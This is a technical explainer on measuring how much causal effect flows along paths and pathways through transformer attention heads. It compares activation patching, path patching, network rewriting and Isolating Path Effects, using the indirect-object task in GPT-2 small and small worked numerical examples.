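# Measuring causal pathways through attention heads in transformers

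## What is a pathway through attention heads, and what would it mean for it to carry a task's effect?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. Researchers often explain how a trained transformer does a task by describing a pathway through internal units called attention heads. Some heads pick up a piece of information, later heads use what the earlier ones produced, and the last heads push the model's output toward the right answer. Measuring a pathway means working out how much it contributes to the model's success at the task, separately from whatever else the same heads do.

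Measuring pathways through attention heads is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts. Much of its vocabulary comes from causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause among the intermediate steps that transmit it. Researchers have not settled on one definition of a pathway's effect, and the definitions in use can give different numbers for the same heads in the same model.

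### How signals travel inside a transformer

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the last position's vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The model assigns higher probabilities to tokens with higher logits.

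Each layer contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between token positions. At each position, it computes a query and compares it with the keys at that position and every earlier one. Positions with better matches get more weight. The head then computes the weighted sum of the values at those positions and writes the result at the query's position. An MLP transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model and the standard test case in this research, has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in total. The usual label for a head gives the layer and then the head, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

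Each head and MLP takes its input from the residual stream, a running sum at each token position, and adds its output to that sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever a component adds stays there unless a later component writes something that cancels it. A head in layer 2 can therefore send a signal to a head in layer 9 without passing through any component in between. It can also send one directly to the output, since the model computes the logits from the final state of the stream. Heads within one layer run in parallel, so they cannot send signals to each other.

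A signal can enter a receiving head through its query or key, which changes where the head attends, or through its value, which changes what the head copies. Describing a pathway only as "head A feeds head B" doesn't distinguish between these effects.

### The running example: finding the indirect object

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A model can solve it by dropping the name that occurs twice and outputting the other.

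The sentence above is a clean prompt, one on which the model does the task. A corrupted prompt matches it except for the information that determines the answer. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, for example "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The sentence is still grammatical, but no name occurs twice and no single answer stands out.

The model's score is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 clean prompts, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. The task effect is the change in this score between the clean and the corrupted prompt, with the same two names scored in both. Nothing in the random-name prompt favours Mary over John, so the logit difference there should average about zero, and the task effect is close to 3.56.

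Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend measuring the logit difference between the right and wrong names rather than the probability of the right one. The logit difference ignores components that raise both logits equally, and it is roughly linear in the residual stream, so contributions to the stream translate into contributions to the score. But damage that only lowers the wrong name's logit also raises the difference, even though the right name's logit hasn't risen, so they advise checking the individual logits.

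Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 heads in seven groups. The table lists them roughly in the order the signal reaches them.

| Group | Heads | Where they act in the example | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", looking back at the first "John" | Mark "went" as the word after "John"; Induction heads read this through their keys |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", looking at the first | Signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
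| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", looking at "went" | Give the same signal by way of the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", looking at the second "John" | Steer the Name Movers' queries away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", looking at "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", looking at "Mary" | Write against the name they look at |
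| Backup Name Mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | At the final "to" | Take over name-moving when the Name Movers are knocked out |

The list leaves out the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues did not intervene on in their main experiments. Knocking out every MLP after the first layer lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so a route "through heads" in this model very likely runs through MLPs as well.

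### Activation patching and the sign of an effect

Activation patching is the basic tool for testing whether a component matters. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, the internal values its components compute. They then run the model on the other prompt, replace one component's activation with the saved value, and let the model recompute everything after it. Finally, they compare the output with that of the unpatched run.

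The patch can go in either direction. Noising puts a corrupted value into a clean run and shows what the model needs in order to keep its behaviour. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run and shows what suffices to restore it. Write $Y$ for the output measure. The two effects of a head $h$ are then

$$E_{\text{noise}}(h) = Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{clean, with } h \text{ corrupted})$$

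$$E_{\text{denoise}}(h) = Y(\text{corrupted, with } h \text{ clean}) - Y(\text{corrupted})$$

Both lines subtract the output with the part corrupted from the output with the part clean, so a positive effect means the part supports the task and a negative effect means it works against the task. Papers differ in their sign convention. Wang and colleagues report the change after patching, so their Name Movers show a large drop and their Negative Name Movers a large rise. Under the convention here, the Name Movers have a positive effect and the Negative Name Movers a negative one.

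An effect is always relative to a pair of prompts, as one of their experiments shows. They overwrote the outputs of all four S-Inhibition heads with values from prompts in which Mary and John had traded roles ("Mary gave a drink to"). The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, an effect of +6.71. That is larger than the clean score itself because the right answer on the traded prompt is "John", which makes the task effect about twice 3.55. When they instead took the values from prompts with random names in the same positions, the logit difference fell only to 2.45, an effect of +1.10. The heads and the clean prompts were the same in both cases, but the two corruptions removed different information. The heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and the random-name prompts, which still repeat a name unlike the three-name prompts above, left the position intact.

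Noising and denoising can identify different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with logic gates. Suppose a component C works only when A and B both carry clean signals. Noising either A or B breaks C, so both get a positive effect, while denoising only one of them has no effect. If C needs only one of the two, denoising either one restores C, but noising only one has no effect. Depth creates another difference, because a late component's clean activation already includes the earlier components' contributions. Denoising that component alone can therefore restore the behaviour, which attributes the whole chain's effect to it.

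How much this matters depends on the prompts. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small on the IOI task by each kind of effect. The rankings nearly agreed when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names (a correlation of 0.92), but agreed far less when it used three random names (0.51). Noising is the usual default, they note, but a head may rank differently under denoising.

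### Links, paths and pathways

A link, which many papers call an edge, is a connection from one component to a later one. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), for example, represents a transformer as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs and whose edges are possible routes through the residual stream. Because every component reads from the common sum, every head has a link to every head in a later layer, whether or not anything useful for the task passes along it.

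In *IPE*, a method for scoring whole paths, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) define a path as one unbroken sequence of links from the input to the output. Wang and colleagues apply the word to shorter stretches, from one head to a chosen set of receivers.

The simplest place to see paths is a transformer with attention heads only. If one fixes where each head looks and ignores the normalisation steps, each layer adds a linear function of the stream to the stream. Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be the summed action of the heads in layers 1 and 2. Two layers then multiply the input by a product that expands into a sum:

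$$(1 + H_2)(1 + H_1) = 1 + H_1 + H_2 + H_2H_1$$

Elhage and colleagues use this expansion to describe a model as a collection of end-to-end paths. The 1 is the direct path from input to output, the middle terms are the paths through a single head, and the last term is the paths through one head in each layer. With two heads per layer, there are nine paths, of which one is direct, four go through one head and four go through two.

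At each layer of such a model, a path either skips the layer or goes through one of its $n$ heads, so $L$ layers give $(n+1)^L$ paths. With two heads per layer, two layers give 9 paths, three give 27 and four give 81. The heads of GPT-2 small give $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, even though they have fewer than 10,000 direct links to one another and to the model's input and output. Counting MLPs, token positions and each head's separate query, key and value inputs multiplies the number further. Other architectures also have very many paths. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) reports about $10^{28}$ in a plain network of 12 layers with 128 neurons each.

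A claim about how a model does a task usually concerns a pathway rather than a single path. A pathway is the set of paths that pass through named heads, or groups of heads, in a given order. One example is "Duplicate Token, then S-Inhibition, then Name Mover". If these groups have three, four and three heads, the pathway contains 36 paths, counting only those where each head signals directly to the next. It contains far more if the signal may also pass through MLPs or unnamed heads in between, so a definition has to state whether those indirect paths count.

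The expansion also shows why measurement is difficult. In the simplified model, the output is a sum with one term per path, and each path's share is its term. In a real transformer, the heads' attention depends on the input, and the MLPs and normalisation are nonlinear, so the output no longer splits into separate terms by itself. Assigning a share to a path then requires choosing a rule.

### Three claims about ordered heads

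Accounts of how a model does a task often run together three statements about a pair of heads A and B:

- Importance: A and B each matter to the task, in that patching either one changes the output.
- Transmission: a signal passes from A to B, in that changing A changes what B receives or does.
- Pathway effect: the signal that passes from A to B and on to the output accounts for part of the task effect.

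Showing that two heads matter to a task, and that one affects the other, does not establish that the pathway between them carries any of the task's effect. Suppose head A writes directly to the output and adds 1.0 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary", while head B adds 1.5 based on something it reads from the input. B also reads a signal from A that makes it raise the logits of "Mary" and "John" by 0.8 each. Noising A lowers the logit difference by 1.0 and noising B lowers it by 1.5, so both heads matter, and corrupting A changes B's output. But the pathway from A through B contributes nothing to the logit difference, because it raises both logits equally.

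The distinction can be just as hard to see in real networks. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that look identical when one patches whole components. In the first, A affects the output through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads from A and boosts or dampens the result. Telling them apart requires changing only what passes along a particular link.

Even when every step in a chain holds, the starting point may have no overall effect on the end. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows an example from philosophy. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived had there been no boulder. In the terms used here, the boulder acts by two routes, a deadly one and one through the ducking, and they cancel. The route through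 the ducking holds, but the boulder's overall effect on survival is zero. Such cases could not arise if one intermediate carried all of the influence from start to finish, but a single head cannot do this because, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out, the residual stream gives every head a bypass.

Published papers do not always use terms that reflect these differences. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports "path effects" between heads in a transformer that classifies particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Each effect is the distance the receiving head's output moves when the experimenters patch the sending head. The eleven values range from 0.68 to 1.45 and are good evidence of transmission. However, they are unsigned and in units of the head's output, so they do not show how far the classification would change. *The Same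 But Different* (2024), a study of models trained in different languages, describes path patching as swapping the values of individual heads and adds that on its own it "only identifies important heads". That description fits a test of importance, but path patching as Wang and colleagues introduced it is narrower, since it changes what one head sends to chosen receivers.

In their own IOI experiments, corrupting only what the S-Inhibition heads send to the Name Movers' queries made the Name Movers pay more attention to the first "John", which shows transmission. It also reduced the logit difference, which is evidence of a pathway effect for that part of the route. The evidence for the longer chain is weaker. When they corrupted what the Duplicate Token heads send to the S-Inhibition heads, they let everything after the S-Inhibition heads recompute, so the drop they measured includes every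 onward route from those heads, even any that bypass the Name Movers. Finding how much of the 3.56 passes through all three groups in order would require measuring the whole route.

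## How is the effect of a single path measured?

To measure the effect of one part of a path, an experimenter has to change what a head sends to one destination without changing what it sends elsewhere. Wang and colleagues' path patching does this for the connections from one head to a chosen set of receivers. Two later methods measure complete paths, from the input through several heads to the output.

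### Path patching, run by run

Consider the stretch from S-Inhibition head 8.6 to the queries of the three Name Movers at the final "to". Wang and colleagues use four runs of the model:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run the clean prompt and store every head's output.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but give 8.6 its output from run 1 and hold every other head at its output from run 2. Recompute the MLPs and the normalisation steps. Record the query that each Name Mover would compute from the altered residual stream.
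4. Run the clean prompt once more, insert the recorded queries into the Name Movers, and recompute everything else as usual.

Run 3 works out what would reach the Name Movers if 8.6 alone had its corrupted output. The altered queries change nothing in that run, because the Name Movers' own outputs stay frozen. Run 4 delivers the altered queries and shows how much difference they make. Head 8.6 has its clean output again in run 4, so the signals it sends elsewhere are intact. For a sender $h$ and a set of receiving inputs $R$, the effect in the sign convention used here is

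$$E(h \to R) = Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{clean, with } R \text{ set to its values from run 3})$$

Wang and colleagues average this over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Freezing the other heads in run 3 removes every route from sender to receiver that passes through a third head. The score still includes routes through MLPs, because run 3 recomputes them, so a "direct" path in the paper means one with no other attention head in between. The score also includes the effect of normalisation, which run 3 recomputes too. Normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its size, so a large change in one head's output can rescale everything else the receiver reads.

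The method also does not restrict the routes into the sender or out of the receivers. The sender's corrupted output reflects every change that reached the sender, and everything after the receivers can respond in run 4, including later MLPs and heads. The only exception is between receivers. A change in head 9.9 cannot alter the query of head 10.0, because run 4 fixes that query at its recorded value.

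The receiver can also be the final state of the residual stream. Run 4 then only converts that state into logits, and the score is the head's direct effect on the output. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers without freezing the other heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Patching only the path from a Name Mover to the output keeps the other heads frozen so they can't compensate, and all three Name Movers then show large positive effects.

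*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), a study of whether different tasks use the same heads, also reports that the method takes four forward passes, and applies them to one sending head at a time. But runs 1 and 2 do not depend on the sender, so an experimenter can store their results and reuse them. Measuring the direct effect of all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the output then takes about 146 full runs per pair of prompts, instead of 576.

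The procedure also works in the denoising direction. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* reports direct effects measured this way for six heads, and four are negative, the lowest at −2.95. According to the paper, these four are negative because the heads' clean outputs depend on a clean signal from an earlier head, and the corrupted run lacks that signal.

Later papers use the name "path patching" for somewhat different interventions. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it for a single link as replacing only the message on that link and subtracting the resulting output measure from the normal one. In a graph where MLPs are separate nodes, a link between two heads excludes the routes through MLPs that Wang and colleagues include. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) describes holding all other components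 fixed, which read literally means freezing the MLPs too. These choices can change the score even when the sender and receiver are the same.

*The Key Handoff* (2026) patches differences instead of whole activations to study how models that combine attention with other kinds of layer look up stored information. The experimenters made an intervention and recorded how it changed the output of each head in one layer. They then added those changes, for chosen heads only, to an otherwise unmodified run. In layer 40 of Nemotron-H, eight heads transmitted most of the effect. The method tests a two-step route, from the intervention to the chosen heads and on to the output, with everything after those heads free to respond.

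### Query, key and value links

Path patching can target a receiving head's query, keys or values separately. Leaving out a scaling constant and a final linear map, a head's output at position $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

Here $q_i$ is the query at position $i$, while $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value at position $j$. The softmax turns the match scores into positive weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to one. Each kind of link changes a different part of the formula:

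| Link | Where the sender's signal must arrive | What it changes | Example in the IOI task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The position the head writes to | Where the head attends from that position | S-Inhibition to Name Mover, at the final "to" |
| Key | A position the head attends to | How much weight that position gets from itself and every later position | Previous Token to Induction, at "went" |
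| Value | A position the head attends to | What the head copies from there, with the weights unchanged | Duplicate Token to S-Inhibition, at the second "John" |

Suppose a Name Mover head puts weight 0.8 on "Mary" and 0.2 on "John". Full weight on "Mary" would add 3 to the logit difference and full weight on "John" would subtract 3, so the head contributes 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8. If a corrupted query evens out the weights, the contribution drops to zero, so the effect through the query is +1.8. If a corrupted value removes what the head copies from "Mary", the contribution drops to −0.6, so the effect through the value is +2.4. Corrupting both gives a contribution of −1.5 and an effect of +3.3. This is less than 4.2, the sum of the separate effects, because the head scales each value by its attention weight.

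A head can have opposite effects on a task through different inputs of a later head. Wang and colleagues found that Duplicate Token heads 0.1 and 3.0 support the IOI task through the values of the S-Inhibition heads, but that their effect through the keys has the opposite sign. Changing the whole input of the S-Inhibition heads would mix the two effects. Three other heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, stood out only through the keys. Paths through the queries had no significant effect.

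A link can also be missing from a published circuit because nobody measured it. Wang and colleagues patched only the queries of the Name Movers. They left out the values because these heads appear to copy the name tokens themselves, and the keys because "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to carry much information about the task. Both reasons are plausible, but they don't replace measuring the effects through the values and keys.

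*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (2026) names each type of patching after the link it tests. "V-patching" replaces the value-side input to a receiver to test whether the receiver reads what the sender wrote at the attended position. "Q-patching" replaces the query-side input to test whether the sender changes where the receiver attends.

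This is more complicated in many recent models, where several heads share one set of keys, so overwriting a key affects all of those heads. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) examines a model in which four query heads share each set of keys. The paper's patch for a single head changes what that head reads without changing the keys the other three use.

Some methods leave out query and key links. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, describes attribution graphs, which trace how a model's internal features influence one another. The method freezes the attention patterns to keep those influences linear, so the graphs do not show why heads attend where they do. Such a graph can follow a signal that a head copies, but it would miss the step from the S-Inhibition heads to the Name Movers, which works by changing where the Name Movers attend.

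### Giving every path its own input

Wang and colleagues' procedure handles one sender and one set of receivers. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) generalised it to any set of paths from input to output. The generalised method rewrites the network so that each path starts from its own copy of the input. An experimenter can then corrupt one path by corrupting its copy.

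Their example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the running sum:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times on the right, once for each path. Numbering the appearances gives a function of four inputs:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Here $x_0$ feeds the direct path, $x_1$ the path through $f_0$ alone, $x_2$ the path through $f_1$ alone, and $x_3$ the path through $f_0$ and then $f_1$. Setting all four to the same input recovers the original network. To measure the path through both layers, set $x_3$ to the corrupted input $x'$ and leave the others at the clean input $x$. The effect is

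$$G(x) - G_T(x, x, x, x') = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) - f_1\big(f_0(x') + x\big)$$

Layer $f_0$ now sends its corrupted output to $f_1$ and its clean output to the final sum. Ordinary experiments cannot give one variable two values at once, and causal inference has long treated this as an obstacle. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain that when a variable lies both on the path of interest and on a route around it, standard interventions cannot recover the effect along the path. The residual stream creates this situation throughout a transformer, but an experimenter who controls the computation can send different values to different destinations. The effect along a path can therefore be measured in a network even where it could not be measured in, say, a medical trial.

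Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues identify their construction with the path-specific effect from causal mediation analysis, the effect that travels along selected paths while all the others stay at a reference value. Either prompt can supply that reference. Holding the other paths clean and corrupting one gives what Liu and colleagues call the remove-one effect, and holding the others corrupted and making one clean gives the keep-one effect:

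$$E_{\text{remove}}(p) = Y(\text{all paths clean}) - Y(p \text{ corrupted, the rest clean})$$

$$E_{\text{keep}}(p) = Y(p \text{ clean, the rest corrupted}) - Y(\text{all paths corrupted})$$

We can measure a path's effect by noising, which corrupts that path and keeps the others clean, or by denoising, which keeps that path clean and corrupts the others. The two measurements agree in a linear network but can differ in a nonlinear one, since a path's effect may depend on what the other paths carry. For a single path, the formal definition that Vaidvanathan and colleagues reproduce gives the denoising effect, also called the keep-one effect. Wang and colleagues use noising.

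Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues mostly use the rewriting for a different purpose. They state which paths matter, corrupt all the others, and check how little the output changes. Their score is the proportion explained,

$$1 - \frac{\text{average change with only the other paths corrupted}}{\text{average change with every path corrupted}}$$

where "change" is usually an absolute difference. A score near 100% means that the chosen paths are sufficient to reproduce the behaviour. It does not give the size of any one path's effect, and it has no sign.

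One test of the method used the two induction heads in a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. In the standard account, an induction head's query and value each depend only on the token at their own position, and its key depends only on a previous-token head in the first layer. The test treated these as three hypotheses and scored them on a scale where 0% means the model does no better than when every path through the two induction heads is corrupted. The value hypothesis scored 64.1%, the query hypothesis 48.7% and the key hypothesis about 53%. All three together scored only 28.2%.

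Much of the shortfall came from a route missing from the textbook account. First-layer heads often attend to the current token, which gives later heads a second copy of that token's information. Adding those paths raised the value score to 86.2% and the query score to 72.6%. After further additions, including paths from several recent tokens, the combined hypothesis reached 73.5%. The links in the textbook account are real, but the induction heads also use information from neighbouring paths.

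The paths an experimenter can measure depend on how they divide the network into parts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues split attention layers into heads and activations into token positions, and they note that one could also split an activation into its average and the remainder. Each split creates new paths to measure without changing the model's output.

### Passing on only the changed message

The fully written-out network needs one copy of the input per path, which means trillions of copies for GPT-2 small. To measure a single path, the experimenter keeps almost all of those copies clean and only has to follow the change along that path. Brunello and colleagues do this in Isolating Path Effects (IPE).

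Take a path with three steps, $a \to b \to c \to d$, where $a$ is the input embedding, $b$ and $c$ are components, and $d$ is the output. Let $x_b$ be everything $b$ reads from the residual stream in the clean run, including the message from $a$, and let $f_b$ be the function $b$ computes. IPE starts with a change in the message from $a$, which can take either of two forms:

$$\Delta m_a = -f_a(x_a) \quad \text{(removal)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Delta m_a = f_a(x'_a) - f_a(x_a) \quad \text{(replacement)}$$

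Removal deletes the message. Counterfactual replacement swaps it for the message from the corrupted prompt, where $a$ has the input $x'_a$. The change then passes from node to node:

$$\Delta m_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta m_a) - f_b(x_b)$$

$$\Delta m_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta m_b) - f_c(x_c)$$

Finally, IPE adds $\Delta m_c$ to the clean final state of the residual stream, $r$, and computes the output from the sum. In the sign convention here, the effect of the path is $Y(r) - Y(r + \Delta m_c)$.

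At each step, only the next node on the path receives the change, and that node's other inputs stay clean. For instance, node $c$ receives the change in $b$'s message but still gets the clean message from $a$. The change in $b$ also never reaches the output directly, as it would in path patching.

For example, suppose $b$ reads a total of 3 in the clean run, 2 of which comes from $a$, and the corrupted prompt would lower $a$'s message to 1. Let $f_b(x) = \max(0, x - 1.5)$ and $f_c(x) = x/2$, and let each unit that $c$ writes add 1 to the logit difference.

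| Step | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Change in $a$'s message | 0 − 2 = −2 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Change in $b$'s message | $f_b(1) - f_b(3)$ = 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 | $f_b(2) - f_b(3)$ = 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 |
| Change in $c$'s message | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| Effect of the path | +0.75 | +0.5 |

Replacement is the version that fits the task effect, because it compares the clean prompt with the corrupted one. Removal also takes away what the two prompts share, and it can push a component into a state that no real prompt produces. Wang and colleagues similarly avoided setting head outputs to zero, because later components may rely on a head's average output and zeroing gave noisy results. In Brunello and colleagues' tests on the IOI task, replacement and removal recovered somewhat different sets of components.

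The recursion computes the same quantity as the rewritten network. In the two-layer example, the change in $f_0$'s message is $f_0(x') - f_0(x)$. Adding it to $f_1$'s input gives $f_1(f_0(x') + x)$, as in the formula for $G_T(x, x, x, x')$. So IPE with replacement gives the remove-one effect of one path, as long as both methods divide the network into the same nodes and links. When a node is an attention head, the formula as written changes its query, keys and values together. Separating those links requires adding the change to only one of the three.

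The final score also depends on the output measure. When Brunello and colleagues remove a path, they measure the percentage drop in the right token's logit. A path that raises "Mary" and "John" equally would therefore count as helpful, which it would not if they used the logit difference between the two names. When they replace a path, they average the rise in the corrupted answer's probability, as a fraction of its old value, and the fall in the clean answer's probability, as a fraction of its new value. Because these are ratios, a tiny probability that triples can produce a large score.

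### The methods compared on one path

Consider three heads, A, B and C, in successive layers, and the path from the input through A, B and C to the output. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the network is linear. Changing the prompt from corrupted to clean raises A's output by 1. Each unit from A adds 1 to B and 0.3 to C, and each unit from B adds 1 to C. The same change in prompt also raises B by 0.5 and C by 0.2 directly, not through another head. At the output, each unit from A adds 0.5 to the logit difference, each unit from B subtracts 0.4, and each unit from C adds 1. The path through all three heads therefore raises the logit difference by 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.0.

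| Measurement | Other paths in the score | Score | Full runs per prompt pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching of A | From A straight to the output, through B only, and through C only | 1.4 | 3 |
| Path patching, A to B | From A through B to the output, skipping C | 0.6 | 4 |
| Path patching, B to C | From the input to B and C, skipping A | 1.5 | 2 more |
| Path patching, C to the output | Every other route into C | 2.0 | 1 more |
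| Network rewriting or IPE, this path only | None | 1.0 | 1, plus recomputing the three heads |

None of the three path patching scores equals the effect of the path, and neither does any simple combination of them, such as their product (1.8) or their minimum (0.6). This is because each link is measured separately. Patching B to C uses the whole change in B, including the third of it that did not come from A. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that included IPE, makes the same distinction between patching a link, which affects a set of paths that share it, and IPE, which changes a single path.

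IPE also takes less compute per path. It stores each component's input during one clean run, then recomputes only the components on the path. In GPT-2 small, that means recomputing three of the 156 heads and MLPs, plus the final step to the logits. Network rewriting can take as little compute if the software stores and reuses repeated terms, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' software does. Otherwise, the compute it needs grows with the number of paths.

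The example leaves out MLPs, which the methods treat differently. Suppose an MLP between A and B relays part of A's signal, adding another 0.2 to B for each unit from A. Path patching from A to B includes the relayed part, so its score rises from 0.6 to 0.72. IPE still gives the original path 1.0 and scores the path through the MLP separately, at 0.2.

In GPT-2 small, a signal that passes through heads 3.0, 8.6 and 9.9, and through no other head, can use or skip each of the 12 MLPs. This gives 4,096 paths, even before counting token positions or separate query, key and value links. Path patching from 3.0 to 8.6 measures the combined effect of the 32 routes through the five MLPs between them, while IPE scores every path individually. GPT-2 small cannot do the IOI task without its later MLPs, so the one path that skips every MLP may carry only a small part of what a researcher means by "Duplicate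 Token, then S-Inhibition, then Name Mover".

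## How are path effects added up into a pathway effect?

A pathway through three named heads can contain thousands of paths once MLPs count as possible stops along the way, so measuring it means combining their effects. Researchers have no standard definition of the result. At least three quantities could pass for a pathway's effect:

- Link sum: measure each link along one route separately, then add the scores.
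- Path sum: score every path that goes through the named heads in the given order, then add those scores.
- Joint effect: corrupt all of those paths in the same run and measure the change in the output.

The path sum has the clearest formal definitions. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defines a pattern as an ordered sequence of nodes in the network. A pattern's influence is the sum over all paths that visit those nodes in order, whatever other nodes they pass through in between. Liu and colleagues define a similar sum for any part of a network. Path patching measures the joint effect of the routes from one head to its receivers or, in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' version, of any set of paths. The link sum is mostly informal, and readers get it by adding up the scores printed along a route in a circuit diagram.

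The word "path" alone doesn't show which quantity a paper measures. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* uses "path effects" for the scores of single links, so adding them along a route would give a link sum. That sum would mean little, because each score is a distance in the output of a different receiving head.

### The three quantities in a small linear network

Take a network with an input $x$, three heads in successive layers and an output $y$:

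$$A = x, \qquad B = 2A - 3x, \qquad C = A + B, \qquad y = 9x - 4A + C$$

The corrupted prompt has $x = 0$ and the clean prompt has $x = 1$. On the corrupted prompt, A, B, C and the output are all 0. On the clean prompt, A is 1, B is −1, C is 0 and the output is 5, so the task effect is 5.

In a linear network, the effect of a path is the change in the input multiplied by the weight of each link along the way. Five paths lead from the input to the output:

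| Path | Weights multiplied | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Input → output | 9 | +9 |
| Input → A → output | 1 × (−4) | −4 |
| Input → A → C → output | 1 × 1 × 1 | +1 |
| Input → A → B → C → output | 1 × 2 × 1 × 1 | +2 |
| Input → B → C → output | (−3) × 1 × 1 | −3 |
| All paths | | +5 |

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how much the route through A, B and C contributes, and patches its links one at a time. Corrupting a link gives its receiver the sender's corrupted value, while every other receiver still gets the clean one.

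| Corrupted link | Output | Link effect | Paths that use the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 3 | +2 | A → B → C (+2) |
| B → C | 6 | −1 | A → B → C (+2), B → C (−3) |
| C → output | 5 | 0 | A → C (+1), A → B → C (+2), B → C (−3) |

The three link effects sum to +1, but the path through all three heads has an effect of +2. Each link effect is the total for all paths that use the link, so the sum counts some paths more than once and includes paths other than the one being measured. Here it counts the path through all three heads three times, the path through B and C twice, and the path through A and C once, which gives 3 × 2 − 2 × 3 + 1 = 1. Adding the link from the input to A, which has an effect of −1, would bring the sum to zero.

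Link effects add up correctly over a set of links that every path crosses exactly once. The three links into the output have effects of +9, −4 and 0, and the three links out of the input have effects of +9, −1 and −3. Both sets sum to 5. The effects of all eight links sum to 3, because that sum counts longer paths more often than shorter ones.

To compute the path sum, the experimenter has to specify whether the signal may pass through other heads between the named ones. If the pathway is "A, then C" and A must signal directly to C, the effect is +1. If the signal may also pass through B, the effect is +1 + 2 = +3. To get the joint effect of the same two paths, the experimenter corrupts what A sends to both B and C, but lets A send its clean value to the output. Then B is −3, C is −3 and the output is 9 − 4 − 3 = 2, so the joint effect is 5 − 2 = +3. The path sum and the joint effect are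 always equal in a linear network but can differ in a nonlinear one.

### Corrupting any of the links, or only paths that use all of them

A joint effect also depends on which paths the experimenter corrupts. Corrupting the links A → B, B → C and C → output in one run leaves the output at 5, because C's clean and corrupted values are both zero, so the effect is 0 rather than +2. This experiment corrupts every path that uses at least one of the links, but the pathway contains only the path that uses all three. The same route therefore has a link sum of +1, a path sum of +2 and a joint link effect of 0.

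*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests a route of four attention links in a trained model, using held-out data and a route fixed in advance. Removing all four links together reduced the paper's score by 0.532 on average (the joint effect). Removing them one at a time gave effects that sum to 0.472 (the link sum). The paper describes the route as "partly synergistic", meaning that the links do more together than separately.

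That may be right, but the gap alone does not prove it, because links in different layers can lie on the same paths. The small network above has a gap between its link sum and its joint effect without any interaction. The evidence that the route matters is stronger. Random sets of four links had a median effect of 0.055, and 95% of them scored below 0.254. One random set reached 1.022, so the chosen route is unusually strong but not the strongest possible.

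Subtraction is another way to isolate a pathway. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) measures the effect of a neuron, a single unit inside an MLP, then measures it again with a later attention head held at its base value. The difference is the part of the neuron's effect that disappears when the head cannot respond. The paper calls this difference "routed sufficiency" and uses it to sort neurons by whether they act through one of two heads, both or neither.

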